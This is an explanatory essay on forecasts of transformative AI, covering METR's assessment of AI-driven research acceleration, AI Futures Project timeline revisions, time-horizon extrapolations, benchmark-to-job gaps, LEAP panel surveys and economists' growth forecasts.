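The comparison has since become less clear. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the abilities of Anthropic's models have grown about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the increase. He puts this several months ahead of the scenario.

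That may be right, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers also vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, gives Kokotajlo's estimate as twofold. It also cites a METR study that found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged four times. AI research could be well behind the scenario or ahead of it, depending on which estimate is most accurate. The scenario's most important date is March 2027, about three months away, when AI becomes better than the best human programmers at their whole job.

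## What do current timelines for transformative AI rest on?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its timelines (forecast dates for AI milestones) much earlier. All its forecasters now think AI will probably be able to take over AI research during 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). In the spring, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel had put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050.

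The table lists the main timelines. The company target comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and the date for the laboratory heads comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The Metaculus date is the one 80,000 Hours gave in early 2025. The two sceptics, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company that builds training tasks for AI, gave their date to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

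| Source | What it predicts | Date | Method | How the date has moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the world's best human team | Probably 2027 | Trend models and judgement | In August Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all desk work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | Trend models and judgement | Earlier |
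| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher working under human supervision | March 2028 | Company target | Unchanged since 2025 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, by April 2025 | AGI, each in his own sense | By 2030 | Judgement, with sight of unreleased models | Amodei's moved later during 2025 |
| Metaculus, early 2025 | General AI, including a robot that assembles a model car | 2031 | Combined forecast of the site's users | About 50 years away in 2020, and later again during 2025 |
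| Erdil and Besiroglu, April 2025 | AI that can do any remote job | 2045 or later | Judgement | Besiroglu's did not move earlier with most others' before 2025 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI at all non-physical work, if it comes by 2100 | 2047 | Survey median | Asked once |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI at all non-physical work, if it comes by 2100 | 2050 | Survey median | Asked once |

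Kurzweil's 2029 and the 2047 from the 2023 survey of AI researchers both fall inside this range.

The LEAP panellists gave dates for AGI on the assumption that it arrives before 2100, which the median panellist thought 80% likely, so their overall forecast is later than those dates suggest. A panellist who gave the median answer to both questions would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%. Since the experts' upper quartile was 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. The AI Futures Project's dates are also conditional. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although the group is urging governments and companies to do so.

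Most of these dates have moved more than once. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares forecasts that 15 sources made between 2023 and April 2026. Most forecasts moved earlier until 2025, several moved later during 2025, and every forecaster who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. FutureSearch points out that good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next month already has a reason to choose it now.

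### What the dates refer to

Forecasters use "AGI" for several different levels of capability. An AI could write all of a company's code without knowing which experiments are worth running, and it could do both and still be unable to rewire a house. News reports often omit the definition and the date of the forecast. For example, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) appeared in October 2026 but gave a figure that Kokotajlo had published in January. By October his group had moved its dates earlier twice, and in August his median for fully automated coding was November 2027.

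Including physical work adds years to a forecast. The Metaculus question requires a robot with skilled hands, while LEAP's covers only desk work. Wording alone can also shift the forecast date by decades, as it did in the survey of AI researchers.

But definitions don't fully explain the largest gap in the table. LEAP's definition requires an AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The AI Futures Project sets a higher bar, an AI that beats the top experts, but expects it about twenty years sooner. Some of the gap arises because LEAP also requires the system to be on sale, and because a single occupation where AI falls short is enough to delay the date. LEAP's panel also answered before most of the year's advances. Together, these differences might account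 for several years.

The remaining disagreement is about what happens after AI can do research. The AI Futures Project thinks automated researchers will quickly produce AI that can do the rest of desk work, so it forecasts milestones close together. Someone who doubts this has to allow time for each kind of work separately.

### How a trend becomes a date

A trend-based forecast starts with METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR measures these horizons on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

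The forecaster next estimates how fast the horizon grows. METR (2026) estimated that it doubled every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. The forecaster then picks a horizon that would count as automation and calculates when the trend would reach it.

Suppose that on January 1, 2027 the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, and that an AI can replace programmers once its horizon is a working year of 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long, or almost exactly seven doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, seven doublings take 28 months, and AI can replace programmers in May 2029. The table gives the dates under other assumptions.

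| Doubling time | Threshold of one working month (160 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) | Three working years (6,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | February 2028 | May 2029 | November 2029 |
| 6 months | August 2028 | July 2030 | April 2031 |
| 12 months | April 2030 | January 2034 | July 2035 |

At the fastest pace, a doubling every four months, tripling the threshold from one year to three delays the date by only six months. Tripling the doubling time to twelve months delays it by almost five years. Errors in the starting point matter less than either. If METR's figure is wrong by a factor of 2.3, as ErnestScribbler thinks possible, the date moves by about five months at the fastest pace.

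In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to four and his threshold from three years to one. Those two changes would bring the date in the example forward by 19 months. His actual median for automated coding moved by a similar amount, about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

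The last step allows for AI speeding up its own research. Suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28, and the date becomes September 2028. The threshold also matters less, because raising it from one working year to three now adds under three months. But infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months on this curve, so the horizon becomes infinite in May 2030. Small changes to the 10% figure, which nobody can measure well, have large effects.

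In the same example, a horizon of 16 hours would reach a working year in January 2050 if it doubled every 39 months, about a ninth of the recent pace. A forecaster who says 2050 must therefore think that the trend will nearly stop or that it doesn't measure what matters, not just that it will slow somewhat.

### Replacing time horizons

The AI Futures Project has come to doubt the threshold, writing in its August *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* that it might be impossible to name any horizon that corresponds to automated coding. The group added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the group extrapolates the part above 1.

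Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and treated an uplift of 20 as full automation. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the estimate is May 2028.

His estimate of the present uplift is the weak point. The same calculation gives September 2027 with the fourfold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported, and May 2029 with a 1.2-fold speedup, the top of METR's range. Uncertainty about the present uplift alone therefore shifts the date by up to 20 months.

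The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue and was encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people guessed the inputs for each method.

In November the group revised its dates again, mainly because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. If that share is measured on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

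If researchers worked 1.7 times as fast, overall progress would speed up by less than that, because they would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

The group then ran several simple models. Extrapolating "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's record of how much of its research is done by AI gave late 2027, and extrapolating the speedups its staff reported gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the new estimate, gave February 2027.

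All these results depend heavily on the estimated overall speedup of 1.7. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. At 1.4, AI's share would be about 1.3, which Mowshowitz notes is the top of the range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year. The 1.7 estimate depends partly on Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that, with public models alone, one could see a single jump in the spring and otherwise no change of pace.

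METR may well be right, since it saw evidence which Anthropic did not let it publish. But Lifland and colleagues call their analysis highly preliminary and have not worked out why their earlier model failed. The method's results moved this far in three months and could move back as quickly.

### Are benchmarks jobs?

METR cautions against treating a model's time horizon as a measure of whether it can do a job. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour task is one that a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, could finish in eight hours. Someone who knows the company's software would get much more done in that time. Most jobs also involve working with other people, which the test tasks do not.

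Horizons also depend heavily on how easily a program can check the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts horizons on easily checked software tasks at about 20 times those on METR's set, and horizons on ordinary work inside AI companies at a half to a third of those on METR's set. This is probably because training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for success, works best when a computer can tell at once whether the model has succeeded. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is hard to check this way.

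Naam finds a far larger gap. For matched models, he estimates that the 80% horizon implied by the benchmarks is 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own staff's work and 41 times Google's.

A constant gap would delay the forecast but not overturn it. If horizons on real work are a third as long, the trend needs another 1.6 doublings, or about six months at a doubling time of four months. Even a 33-fold gap adds only five doublings, or 20 months. The doubling time also seems to vary much less between benchmarks than the horizon does. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours on a set of unusual machine learning problems, compared with METR's 12 hours, yet finds a doubling time of 4.8 months.

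The objection that the gap is widening would push these forecasts back the most if correct, because the horizon on real work would then be doubling more slowly, and the doubling time affects the date most. Naam says the gap is widening, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew dramatically more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. Four months at one company can't settle the matter, and Redwood Research did not think the gap was growing quickly.

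### Do trends bend?

Earlier forecasters made large errors by extending exponential curves, and there is a specific reason to expect the current AI trend to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, attributes the faster doubling of AI time horizons since 2024 to reinforcement learning. AI companies initially used little of their computing power for it, so they could increase that amount many times over. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of their total computing power, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The analysis forecast a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027.

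METR replies that an exponential fits the record better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates to infinity, and that it sees no sign of levelling off. It can't rule out an S-curve, because an S-curve looks exponential early on, when tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of its ceiling. The slowdown has not appeared so far in 2026, though the analysis also gave 2027 as a date for it. METR's study of Anthropic points to the opposite of a slowdown.

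Other sceptics doubt the current technology more than they doubt the trend. Voss cites a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. François Chollet, who created a well-known test of abstract reasoning, said in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. A researcher could agree with the survey's majority and still expect AGI soon, because they might think it needs a new idea and expect someone to have it next year. The survey also predates most of the progress in mathematics and programming.

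The third objection is that companies will adopt AI slowly. AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, and Todd, who expects AGI early, says he predicted that. Slow adoption doesn't contradict most timelines, which concern what AI can do, but it matters more for transformative AI, which requires large economic effects. The evidence for slow adoption is mixed. Todd reports that forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

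AI research is also the work where adoption should be fastest, because the companies that build AI do it themselves. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company does not expect overall progress to speed up as much as its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still choose OpenAI's research priorities and judge the results.

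### Asking what the panel will think

LEAP's AGI question is one of those that the panel itself settles, because nobody is going to test an AI in every desk occupation. Respondents estimate the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year when this will happen.

Resolving a question by a panel's opinion lets the organisers ask about something important without writing a test for it, and still reward accurate answers. But forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. If AGI arrives in 2040 and half the panel takes three years to accept it, the correct answer is 2043.

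In 2025, a LEAP question described three scenarios for the end of 2030 and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the "rapid" one, it outperforms any freelance programmer and shortens years of research to months or days. The average expert said 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", but the institute first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

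Readers correctly objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert who felt sure that 23 panellists in every 100 would choose "rapid" would answer 23%, even if she saw no chance of "rapid" winning the most votes. One of the researchers defended the original presentation, arguing that a crowd's expected votes can stand in for a probability. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the problem by asking directly for the probability of a majority.

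Readers also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, and that panellists could not choose anything slower. The question asked only for the best match, so someone who expected no progress could still pick "slow". But the label may have made the progress in that scenario seem like the least anyone could expect. The complaint looks weaker for software now, since AI often completes programming tasks of a day or more. It is still reasonable for the scenario's household robots, which unload dishwashers.

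### Would AGI change the economy?

Economists doubt that even very capable AI would have effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was that the US economy would grow 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters usually expect 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run.

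The researchers also asked what would happen in the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work by 2030. Economists expected growth of 3.5% a year, which would resemble the boom after the Second World War and double the economy in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. The full group of experts attributed to AI about half of a similar fall, or some 10 million jobs. On the usual definition, most of these economists are not forecasting transformative AI.

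Their reasons included slow adoption and infrastructure shortages. Another reason in the literature is that when AI makes some services cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on things it can't do, and those things hold back growth.

Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. Karger and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.07 percentage points a year, and others of up to 1.3 points. Over ten years, Acemoglu's figure would add less than 1% to output and the highest about 14%. Acemoglu published his estimate in 2024, when AI could do far fewer tasks reliably, so it is probably too low now.

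At the other extreme, some economic models predict that growth would keep accelerating if AI automated research as well as production, because more output would pay for more research, which would raise output again. Erdil and Besiroglu are sceptical about the date of transformative AI, but their forecasts of its effects are among the boldest. If AI can broadly replace human labour, they put the chance of this kind of accelerating, or "explosive", growth by 2100 at about 50%.

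Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagree about the economy in 2050 mainly because they expect highly capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they differ on how fast AI will improve. Knowing exactly when AGI will arrive would therefore not resolve most of their disagreement.

LEAP's panellists have raised their estimates of AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a scale by the statistician Nate Silver on which credit cards are a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity one of the century (8), agriculture one of the millennium (9) and the rise of humans one of the epoch (10). It asked in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 where AI would stand by 2040. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between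 the two groups. The public's average hardly changed.

A technology with effects like the Industrial Revolution's would presumably rank above electricity. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. But the median expert's answers about AGI imply a 20% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a few very high answers can raise an average without raising the median. Both could still be right if AI can change the world as much as agriculture did while failing at some desk jobs.
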